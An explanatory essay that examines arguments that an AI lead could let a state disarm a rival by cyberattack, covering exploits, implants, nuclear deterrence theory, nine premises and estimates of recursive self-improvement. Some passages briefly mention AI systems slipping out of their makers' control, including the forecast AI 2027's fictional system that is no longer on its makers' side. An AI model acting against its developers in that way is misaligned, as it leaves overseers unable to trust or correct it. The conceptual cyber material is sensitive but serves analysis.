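# The premises behind arguments that AI could enable a disarming cyber strike

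## What would it mean to disarm a state by cyberattack?

A disarming cyber strike is a cyberattack that removes a rival's ability to retaliate. No example is publicly known. The idea comes from essays, think-tank papers and forecasts, most of them published since about 2023. They argue that a state far enough ahead in artificial intelligence could find and use enough software flaws to leave its rival unable to retaliate. The idea draws on computer security and on the theory of nuclear deterrence that American strategists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s, two fields that developed separately. Much of the confusion arises because "disarm" has a fairly settled meaning in nuclear strategy but hardly any in computer security.

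Two AI terms also recur in the argument. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more computing hardware.

### How a cyber operation proceeds

A cyberattack usually starts from a mistake in software. Suppose a navy's supply depots use a program that reads delivery notes. The programmer reserved 64 characters of memory for the supplier's name but forgot to make the program check the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, where the computer may be storing a record of what to do next. Usually the program crashes. But an attacker who knows how the memory is laid out may be able to write a "name" whose extra characters direct the computer to the attacker's own instructions. The missing check is a flaw, and the specially written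 name is an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes considerable effort, and many flaws can't be used to do more than crash the program.

The attacker then needs access, which here means getting the poisoned delivery note onto a depot's computer. That computer is rarely the final target, so the attacker uses stolen passwords or further exploits to reach others. On a target computer, the attacker leaves an implant, which is hidden code that stays in the system for later use. An implant used for spying may copy files for years, while one meant for a military strike does nothing visible until the chosen moment, when it produces its effect, perhaps by deleting orders, stopping a pump or putting false readings on a screen.

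The effects of a cyberattack are often temporary, because technicians can reinstall the software, restore the data from backups or switch to a spare system. A strike that disables a command network for a few hours therefore disarms the state only if the attacker exploits the outage before the network recovers.

Attackers most prize the zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The security company Palo Alto Networks distinguishes the flaw from the exploit that triggers it and from the attack that uses the exploit on a live system, though news reports tend to call all three zero-days. The official American definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *zero day attack*, covers hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) as well as ordinary programs. Once the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, which removes the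 flaw from every machine whose owner installs it. Many owners are slow to install patches, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers long after it has stopped being a zero-day.

Some systems are physically separated from outside networks by an air gap. This removes the easy way in, though malicious code can still enter through the files, laptops and spare parts that people carry across. An air gap also makes an implant harder to trigger. An attacker who cannot send a signal to the implant has to build in the trigger beforehand, as a date or an event the code can detect locally, and cannot change that trigger if the crisis comes early.

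### First strikes, second strikes and what is left

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an opening attack and a second strike is the reply. The first strikes that matter here are aimed at the rival's own nuclear forces. A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a first attack with unacceptable damage, usually by nuclear weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", and that a count of weapons before the war reveals little about that capability. Most commentators in the late 1950s took it for granted that two nuclear powers deterred each other simply by owning the bomb. Wohlstetter pointed out that one outdated bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground. The editors who presented his argument in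 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* wrote that a deterrent has to rest on "what we would have left" after an attack.

The principle soon became American policy. In his 1961 budget message, President Kennedy called for forces that could survive a first strike, penetrate the aggressor's defences and inflict "unacceptable loss" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964). Defence Secretary Robert McNamara switched to a doctrine of assured destruction in December 1963, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. In 1966, his standard was a "highly reliable ability to inflict an unacceptable degree of damage" even after a surprise attack (Congressional Record).

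Wohlstetter also broke retaliation down into six hurdles. A retaliatory force must operate affordably and without accidents in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The hurdles come in sequence, so a force that fails at any one of them cannot retaliate. A nuclear first strike works mainly by destroying the weapons. A cyberattack would more naturally target the decision and its communication. These are the functions of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to order and carry out a nuclear launch.

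An attacker might target the links that carry launch orders because destroying every weapon separately is so unlikely to succeed. Suppose a rival keeps 100 nuclear weapons at separate places, and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five weapons survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. But if every launch requires an order sent over the same links, one successful attack on those links stops all 100 weapons, and the chance of disarming the rival is the chance that this one attack succeeds. This second calculation fails if some of the weapons can get their orders by another route, or if their crews may act without any, and the nuclear powers have had decades to think about both possibilities.

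Cold War strategists used the term "splendid first strike" for an attack so complete that no meaningful retaliation follows. Later writers often credit the phrase to Herman Kahn, an American theorist of nuclear war. Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, uses the plainer "disarming first strike", and calls it a nuclear stalemate when neither side can carry one out. In those terms, the boldest recent claims about AI amount to saying that it could end the nuclear stalemate.

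In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace listed three ways a state could defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal, which means finding every submarine and mobile launcher. It could disable the networks that support nuclear decisions and carry them to the forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. She used the term "splendid first strike" only for the first of these. A disarming cyber strike aimed at nuclear retaliation would fall mainly under the second, and it would leave the warheads intact and in place.

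How much retaliation is "meaningful" depends partly on the attacker. Kahn allowed that a government might find the damage threatened by a surviving force unacceptable in normal times, yet risk that same damage in "extreme or desperate circumstances". He also treated this as a question of probability, and considered a side with one chance in four of escaping overwhelming damage if it struck first. Since a state can be disarmed to different degrees, anyone who claims that AI could disarm a nuclear power should say how much retaliation they assume the attacker would accept, and at what odds.

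Deterrence works by making an enemy afraid of the consequences, so it depends on what each side believes about a state's forces as well as on the forces themselves. Kahn drew up a table that compared the real quality of a state's forces with the enemy's opinion of them and the state's own. One row fits a state in the weeks before a well-prepared cyber strike, when its forces would perform badly and the enemy knows this, but the state thinks they are fine. Kahn labelled this self-delusion and called it "dangerous, often fatal", but added that in a balance of terror the deterrent may still work, presumably because an enemy would hesitate to risk everything on being right.

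### Three things a victim might lose

A state that suffers a crippling cyberattack might lose its ability to respond with its own cyberattacks, operate its conventional forces, or retaliate with nuclear weapons. "Disarmed" could reasonably describe any of these cases, though they are very different disasters.

Jim Mitre of RAND, the American research organisation, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He said AGI might bring a capability so proficient at finding and exploiting flaws that it would provide "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". Mitre borrowed the phrase from nuclear strategy but applied it to cyber retaliation. The strike he described would stop the victim from hacking back, but he did not describe it disabling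 the victim's missiles or tanks. Even stopping cyber retaliation would be difficult. A cyber unit can do a lot with ordinary computers and a connection, and any implants it has already placed in the attacker's networks would be beyond the reach of an attack on the victim's networks.

Conventional forces have more targets for a cyberattack, because their supply, communications and air defence all run on software. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, find it easy to imagine that the first country with AGI would win a non-nuclear war, perhaps against all other countries at once. They deny that it would "rule the world", because a defeated state with a working nuclear arsenal could still destroy its conqueror, which gives the conqueror reason to hold back. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's colleague at Carnegie, made the same point to Rodriguez, noting that the United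 States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, yet there are real limits to what it can make Russia do.

To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker has to stop the launch orders, the weapons or the warheads in flight. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons are not networked and so cannot be hacked directly, though they allow that the systems that transmit launch orders might be open to attack. How well nuclear forces would withstand such an attack is a large, separate question, but an argument that a state could lose its cyber retaliation does not establish that it could lose its nuclear retaliation, because the two depend on different equipment and different people. If every computer in a country's cyber command were disabled, a missile submarine on patrol would still have its missiles. Its crew would need a launch order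 they could trust, but that order would not have to come from the cyber command. Evidence that AI systems are good at breaking into company networks is much more directly relevant to the cyber command than to the submarine.

A cyber strike that left a state's nuclear forces intact could still shift the balance of power considerably. Goldstein and Salib note that the American nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with a great advantage in conventional and cyber forces might win many such conflicts without disabling its rival's missiles. Kahn described the steps between a quarrel and all-out war as an escalation ladder, and worried that if a state had nothing to use on the lower rungs, others might not believe its threats about the higher ones. But a strike that spared nuclear forces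 would not make the victim helpless against an invasion, as predicted in the strongest versions of the argument that cyberattacks could disarm a state.

### Hidden premises

A premise is a claim used to support an argument's conclusion. A hidden premise is one that the argument needs but nobody has stated. "The bakery shuts at six and it's only half past five, so we can still get bread" sounds complete, but it assumes that the bakery is less than half an hour away. That may well be true, but people are unlikely to check it because it was left unsaid.

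Wohlstetter found a hidden premise of this kind in the deterrence debate of his day. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that even with these numbers, the conclusion follows only if the ten bombs are certain to arrive. He estimated that if ten thousand missiles were fired at the bombers, the chance of any one bomber surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million, even if the bombers were at ten different sites in very strong shelters.

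The argument for a disarming cyber strike can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, the argument is that AI will find flaws faster than defenders can fix them, and modern armed forces run on software, so the state with the best AI can disarm its rivals. Both premises could be true and still leave open whether the flaws are in the particular systems needed for retaliation, whether an attacker can reach those systems, and whether a commander whose screens have gone dark has another way to give the order.

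## Who argues that AI could make this possible, and what do they assume?

The fear that one party could use AI to overpower everyone else is older than today's AI systems. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant the ability to set up a single world government and dictate the future. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds that the idea is a background assumption in a lot of AI policy writing, often without being named. A mass cyberattack is only one of the ways people have imagined gaining such an advantage. Most of the texts below give it a sentence or two alongside drone swarms, bioweapons and missile defences, so any interpretation of their arguments depends heavily on a few words.

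### What the texts claim

Much of the recent discussion starts from *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expects AI to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, and predicts that one result will be hacking that can "cripple much of an adversary's military force". He also suggests that even the first superintelligences, before they are widely used, might be enough for a decisive advantage, for example through hacking that "could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries", meaning the armed forces of countries without superintelligence. He qualifies this second claim with "perhaps" and limits it to the case of a rapid intelligence explosion.

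Aschenbrenner's argument about nuclear forces relies on means other than hacking. He thinks superintelligence could probably take out a rival's nuclear deterrent, and he lists sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The only possible reference to hacking is "remotely deactivating all the nukes", which he gives in brackets as an example of what some wholly new technology might do. The drones and interceptors would have to be built, and in this passage he writes of a lead of a couple of years. The lead of "mere months" appears in the passage about hacking. Applying the shorter lead to the nuclear claim makes the thesis stronger than either passage supports, though Aschenbrenner somewhat encourages this reading by putting both passages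 under one heading about nuclear deterrents.

He illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31. The example fairly shows what better technology does to a conventional army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Mitre's Senate testimony of March 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, contains the narrower claim about disabling a retaliatory cyberstrike. He drew it from a paper he had written that February with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, and he offered it only as an example of a wonder weapon that AGI "might" bring. In the video of his statement, Mitre mentioned a "splendid first cyber strike" without saying what it would disable. He also offered a counterargument, that in military history, adopting a technology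 well seems to have mattered more than getting it first.

Mitre's claim about disabling a retaliatory cyberstrike is easily broadened when others restate it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled weapons that it credits to the RAND paper and to Aschenbrenner, including advanced cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities". That wording covers retaliation in general, presumably including missiles, but the paper gives no new argument for the larger claim.

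*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries but leave nuclear deterrence in place, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. The paper puts an AI cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure" in the subnuclear class. The weapons it says might erode nuclear deterrence are mostly ways of finding submarines and mobile launchers or of shooting down missiles. The closest to a software attack is a "fog of war machine", which would use elaborate deceptions to confuse the rival about what was happening. Although the paper bases a theory of mutual sabotage on the fear of AI weapons, it does not claim that a cyberweapon would cancel a nuclear deterrent.

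*AI 2027* is a fictional month-by-month forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). In its August 2027 instalment, American defence officials wonder whether AI could be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would "render an opponent blind and defenseless". They ask separately whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. Six months earlier in the story, an American company has an AI system slightly worse than the best human hackers, but it can run thousands of copies, which find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The President uses cyberattacks to sabotage China's leading AI company. The attacks do no serious, immediate damage, because the Chinese have put much of their computing power behind an air gap and divided the site internally. This fictional failure is not evidence that real attacks would fail, and the Americans have little lead left at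 that point because China has just stolen the same AI system. Still, the forecasters evidently did not think that finding flaws faster would be enough by itself against a hardened site.

An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point says it is "certainly possible" that superintelligence will bring a wonder weapon that can override cyber defences and disable command-and-control systems. The phrase sounds confident, but it only rules out impossibility. The article also argues that broadly useful technologies have historically taken years or decades to spread, and that a decisive lead in the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them may be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

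Writers who examine nuclear retaliation directly tend to be more cautious about cyberattack than those who mention it in passing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an undated forum essay, argues that a state with a large technological lead could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or cut off the leaders who command them, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk. Its answer for China is "probably not", since China has its own AI industry and could use the time to harden its forces. It considers the smaller nuclear powers much more exposed. Rodriguez, summing up her interview with Lalwani and Winter-Levy, comes closest to the strong claim. She says cyberattack "may be the most plausible path" to cutting leaders off from their nuclear weapons, because bunkers 700 metres underground are immune to AI-aided targeting but the digital networks that run out of them are not.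 Her guests, however, consider near-certainty "brutally hard" to achieve.

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew attention for their hacking ability, but the claims published since then are not much bolder than earlier ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) says that AI "will" significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve strategically, mainly because it relieves the shortage of experts. This is the firmest wording in any of the texts, but one of the more modest claims. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could upset mutual assured destruction, but through a counterforce strike, which uses nuclear weapons to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger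 and Mueller (2026) treat the overwhelming first-mover advantage as something states expect, and consider the expectation itself dangerous because it drives a race. They would rather make states better able to ride out a rival's breakthrough.

In the most recent text, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report the familiar worries about submarines, launchers and missile defences, along with the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. On cyberattack, they argue that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so that both sides went to war expecting to do well. They add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

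| Text | Date | Claim | Target | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Superhuman hacking shuts down the militaries of countries without superintelligence | Armed forces in general; against nuclear forces he relies mainly on sensors, drones and missile defence | "Perhaps" and "could", given a rapid intelligence explosion |
| Mitre | March 2025 | A "splendid first cyber strike" completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike | Cyber retaliation | "Might" |
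| Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | A cyberweapon suddenly and comprehensively destroys critical infrastructure | Infrastructure; the nuclear deterrent survives | "Could" |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | A six-month lead leaves an opponent "blind and defenseless" | Unspecified | A question from fictional officials |
| Amadori and colleagues | 2025 | Cyberwarfare completely disables retaliatory capabilities | Retaliation of any kind | "Potentially", in a report of other people's views |
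| Rodriguez | Interview of November 2025 | Cyberattack cuts leaders off from their nuclear weapons | Nuclear command and control | "May be the most plausible path", but near-certainty is "brutally hard" |
| Modern War Institute | Undated | A wonder weapon overrides cyber defences and disables command and control | Command and control, nuclear or not | "Certainly possible", followed by doubts |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Undated | A large lead makes a first strike possible, but too uncertain to risk | Nuclear retaliation | Tentative; "probably not" against China |
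| Frelinger and Mueller | April 2026 | States expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming, enduring advantage | Unspecified | An expectation they report |
| Pimpale | June 2026 | A large AI lead upsets mutual assured destruction | Nuclear forces, by nuclear attack | "Could" |
| Sulmeyer | July 2026 | AI expands the strategic potential of cyber operations | Unspecified; no claim about disarming | "Will significantly" |
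| Rendall and colleagues | October 2026 | Secret cyberattacks leave a state compromised before a confrontation | Unspecified | "Might" |

Nobody cited in the table argues in any detail that a cyberattack alone would stop a major nuclear power from retaliating. A reader arrives at that claim by combining the hacking and the short lead from one passage with the nuclear target from another. It is still the claim most worth examining, because it is the one that, if true, would change what nuclear weapons are good for.

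### The argument in nine premises

The strong version of the argument needs nine premises. The first five appear in some form across the texts, and the other four are usually unstated.

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so progress accelerates through better software without waiting for more hardware.
2. At that speed, a lead of a few months becomes a large capability gap, meaning a large difference in what the two sides' AI systems can do at the same moment.
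3. Cyber conflict favours offence, so attacking succeeds more cheaply or more often than defending at equal effort.
4. The rival's important systems share so much software that a manageable number of flaws opens most of them.
5. The attacker can prepare in secret, placing implants in those systems without the rival noticing and removing them.
6. The systems the rival needs for retaliation are among those that an attacker can reach and disable through software.
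7. The effects begin at the same time everywhere and last until retaliation is no longer possible.
8. The attacker can know beforehand that the strike will work, and that its own AI will do as ordered.
9. The attacker's leaders would accept whatever risk remains.

If all nine hold, the state in the lead could disarm its rival and might well choose to.

Amadori and colleagues give the fullest account of acceleration. They argue that once AI does most of the research, the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace, and AI may ease shortages of computing power by speeding up chip design. Any gap between the leader and the others then keeps growing. Aschenbrenner suggests that AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman within months, so a short lead in time could mean a large lead in capability. In *AI 2027*, China is only two months behind in August 2027, but its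 AI makes its research ten times faster, while the American system makes American research 25 times faster.

Arguments that AI would favour offence mostly rely on the number of skilled programmers it could supply. Mitre asks what the government would do if a company announced that it had the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1 per cent. He says this could disrupt the balance between offence and defence but doesn't say which side would benefit, though in his example of a wonder weapon he assumes it would be offence. The same programmers could also fix vulnerabilities, which would help defence.

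Shared software gets less attention than the other four premises. For a weapon to work "comprehensively" or "completely", one stock of flaws would have to open a whole country's systems. The usual reason given for expecting this is software monoculture, the use of the same software across many systems, so that one flaw exposes all of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) includes a related idea, the internet's common-mode failures, in a long list of features of cyber conflict. In a common-mode failure, a single fault brings down many systems at once. The list also describes cyber weapons as likely first-strike weapons and gives surprise a larger role, both of which bear on the premise about secrecy.

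Secrecy here can mean hiding how good a state's AI is or hiding the implants that the AI has placed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a state probably could not hide a superintelligence project because of its scale. A disarming cyber strike depends more on hiding the implants. A rival could know all about the other side's data centres and still not know that its own networks were compromised.

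The usual five premises can all hold and a cyber strike can still fail to disarm its target, so the arguments also rely on unstated premises. Suppose all of a navy's supply depots and bases run the same faulty program for reading delivery notes. The attacker's AI finds the flaw first, and its implants go unnoticed for half a year before stopping every depot on the chosen morning. The missile submarines at sea have food for weeks, and their launch orders don't go through the depots. The navy can still retaliate with nuclear weapons because the attacker never reached the systems needed to launch them.

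There can also be many of those systems. According to the Modern War Institute article, the American nuclear command network has more than 250 separate systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive advantage as the ability to incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously and receive no unacceptable damage in return. Timing matters because an attack that disabled half of a rival's arsenal one day and half the next would give the rival time to use the second half. How long the effects last is just as important. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an attack on nuclear command would more realistically suppress decisions for a few minutes or hours, and that the attacker would need this time to hunt down the remaining weapons. On that view, a cyberattack is the start of a much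 larger attack, in which the attacker still has to find and destroy the rival's submarines.

The premise about foreknowledge requires the attacker to trust both the strike and the AI that finds the flaws and perhaps runs the operation. Rodriguez notes, however, that nobody can test malware of this kind against the real target, and Sulmeyer says cyber operations have usually fallen short of strategists' expectations partly because their effects are hard to predict. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the AI can be trusted central to the view that the leader in AI will dominate. In *AI 2027*, the President wonders whether the AIs are "entirely on our side", and by September 2027 the company's newest system is not on its makers' side.

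Even a government with good reason to expect success would still have to decide whether to strike. Pimpale's definition of decisive strategic advantage requires a plausible political will to act as well as the ability. He recalls the decade or so after 1945 when the Soviet Union could not yet answer an American nuclear attack in kind. Several hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war, but Eisenhower refused because it would kill so many people. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said. That objection might not apply to a cyber strike, since disabling a command network need not kill many people directly. But if the strike failed, the attacker's own people would be at risk. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that a 95 per cent chance of success would change much, because a government that misjudged the other 5 per cent could lose its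 cities.

### How the premises depend on one another

The premises build on one another. If AI progress accelerates, even a short lead gives one side much better AI. If cyber offence also beats defence, systems share software, and the operation stays secret, that side can use its AI to gain hidden access to many of its rival's systems. It can then disarm the rival if those are the right systems and all of them fail together for long enough. It will decide to strike if it knows in advance that the strike would work and accepts the risk.

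A chain of premises like this can be much weaker than it seems. If, for illustration, each premise is 90 per cent likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all nine are true is 0.9 to the power of 9, or about 39 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 63 per cent. These figures are not the probability of a disarming strike, because a state might manage one even if some premises were false, for example by gaining its lead in some other way.

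Some of the premises are also in tension. Shared software lets an attacker use one flaw to open many systems, but one technician who notices the flaw can prompt a patch that fixes it in all of them. A lead of a few months is useful only if preparation takes less time, and an attacker who hurries is more likely to make mistakes that the rival notices. Testing would make the strike more certain, but any realistic test risks revealing it.

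Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that the theoretical risk of losing control of it is highest under those conditions. If they are right, the rapid growth that widens the capability gap also gives leaders less reason to trust the system that would carry out the strike.

Secrecy makes the last decision harder. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once other states know about them. Nuclear weapons are public, so a government can benefit from them for decades without firing one. A cyber strike that relies on undiscovered flaws looks much more like a covert capability, because if the attacker uses it as a threat, the rival starts searching its networks. Leaders who held such a weapon therefore could not easily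 rely on the threat alone. They would have to use it or lose it, and using it would mean accepting the full risk described in the premise about leaders. Partial disclosure might change this if the attacker could prove that it had access to one system without revealing how it got into the rest.

### Earlier lists of assumptions

Several writers have made their own lists of what such arguments need. None of these lists is specifically about cyberattack, so each combines several of the nine premises into one step.

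Katzke and Futerman ask what someone must believe to think that the United States should race to superintelligence. One such belief is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which they say requires two conditions. First, the leap in military capability must be extremely rapid, since otherwise other states would develop their own systems and keep up, or would see the advantage coming and interfere. This corresponds roughly to the premises of acceleration and the capability gap. Second, the leap must undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. This covers every premise from offence dominance to timing. They don't explain how deterrents would be undermined and don't need to, because they accept both conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right about the military advantage.

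They also require states to be reasonably rational and well informed about what superintelligence would mean. This is hard to reconcile with a secret strike, because a rival that understood the danger would have every reason to search its networks, move its launch orders onto equipment that nobody can reach from outside, and perhaps attack first. The argument that AI could enable a disarming strike is strongest if the attacker sees what AI makes possible and the victim doesn't, which conflicts with the premise that states are well informed.

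Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" assembled from other people's statements. Its steps are automated AI research, a lead that feeds on itself, new weapons, and then a strike in which the side that is ahead neutralises every opponent "with little or no cost to itself". They recognise that all of this assumes the developers can keep control of their AI, which most of the texts overlook. But if the strike carries so little cost, the question of how much risk the attacker's leaders would accept hardly arises. Assuming this is reasonable in a summary of what believers in dominance think, but an argument that they are right would be assuming part of what it had to prove.

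In a footnote they quote part of another list, by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds three assumptions beneath the strong version of the AI race. One is that beyond a certain point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. A disarming strike needs a lead that lasts only until the strike is over and the victim can no longer recover. But it also needs the leader's AI to be good enough at one particular task by a particular date, and a lead that would bring large benefits over twenty years might not achieve that.

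According to Pimpale, mutual assured destruction works if the victim's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, they have weapons left to launch, and the damage would matter to the attacker. An attacker has to break at least one of these conditions. A cyber strike on command networks would target the leaders' ability to order retaliation, and one on the missiles' own electronics would target the weapons they have left. Neither would reduce the damage from a weapon that survived, so a cyber strike would have to be close to perfect unless the attacker also had missile defences or shelters. Pimpale lists cyberweapons separately from a nuclear counterforce strike as a possible route to world domination.

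*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a slower route. A state with a large enough lead interferes with its rivals' AI development, builds a decisive economic and industrial advantage, and only eventually turns this into a military one, with wonder weapons as an addition. A government on this path might never need to disable anyone's missiles by cyberattack, but its lead would have to last for years, and its rivals would have all that time to see what was happening.

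## Does the argument need AI that rapidly improves itself?

Most versions of the argument assume that a lead in AI would not take years to produce an advantage. They base this on the first premise, that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that an explosion is certain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress can slow even as the machines doing the research keep getting better.

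### The feedback loop

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends mainly on r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software quality is usually measured by how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a fixed standard. For the standard of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software quality has improved by a factor of 700 since then, or between nine and ten doublings in seven years.

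Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A better algorithm lets the same chips do more research, which leads to the next algorithm sooner. Once software quality has doubled, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling is also harder to get. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of quality, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next four go like this:

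| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 119 months |

If r is above 1, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period (41 months at r = 2). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives this threshold for fully automated research on a constant stock of chips. Software cannot improve without limit, so the model must stop applying at some point, but the formula cannot be used to predict when.

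### Estimates of r, and the need for chips

The case that r could be high enough comes largely from Forethought, a research organisation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from historical data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They give about a 60 per cent chance that progress then keeps accelerating, at least at first. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

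In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges fell on both sides of 1. They consider the measures of research input and output they used very imperfect. An explosion is therefore hard to rule out, but nobody has shown that r is above 1.

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If a company gets a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each researcher has a hundredth as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only 10 per cent.

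Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs need less computing power too, so the same chips could support more and more of them. Their reply holds only if an algorithm discovered in a small experiment also helps without a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that much past progress came from algorithms that help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms bring no further improvement until the company has more chips.

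The question is then how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive. A direct test would give research teams random amounts of each and compare what they achieved. That would be expensive, and only the AI companies could do it properly.

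For a cyber strike, the size of the initial speed-up may matter more than whether r is above 1. An attacker needs AI that is far enough ahead for long enough, which doesn't require endless acceleration. Suppose r is 0.7, the pessimistic value, and software quality used to double once a year. If automation makes research 8 times faster at the start, the first doubling takes six weeks and the first five take about 15 months, nearly four years less than at the old pace, even though progress slows throughout. With an initial speed-up of only 2, the same five doublings take 59 months, one month less than at the old pace.

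### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a lot of AI research under human direction. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no human involved). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work reached level 5. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and calls the index a prototype.

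The share of tasks AI does is different from how much it speeds up the work. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, the project would go only about 1.35 times faster. Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed, which it reaches when AI accelerates research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe it had reached that threshold.

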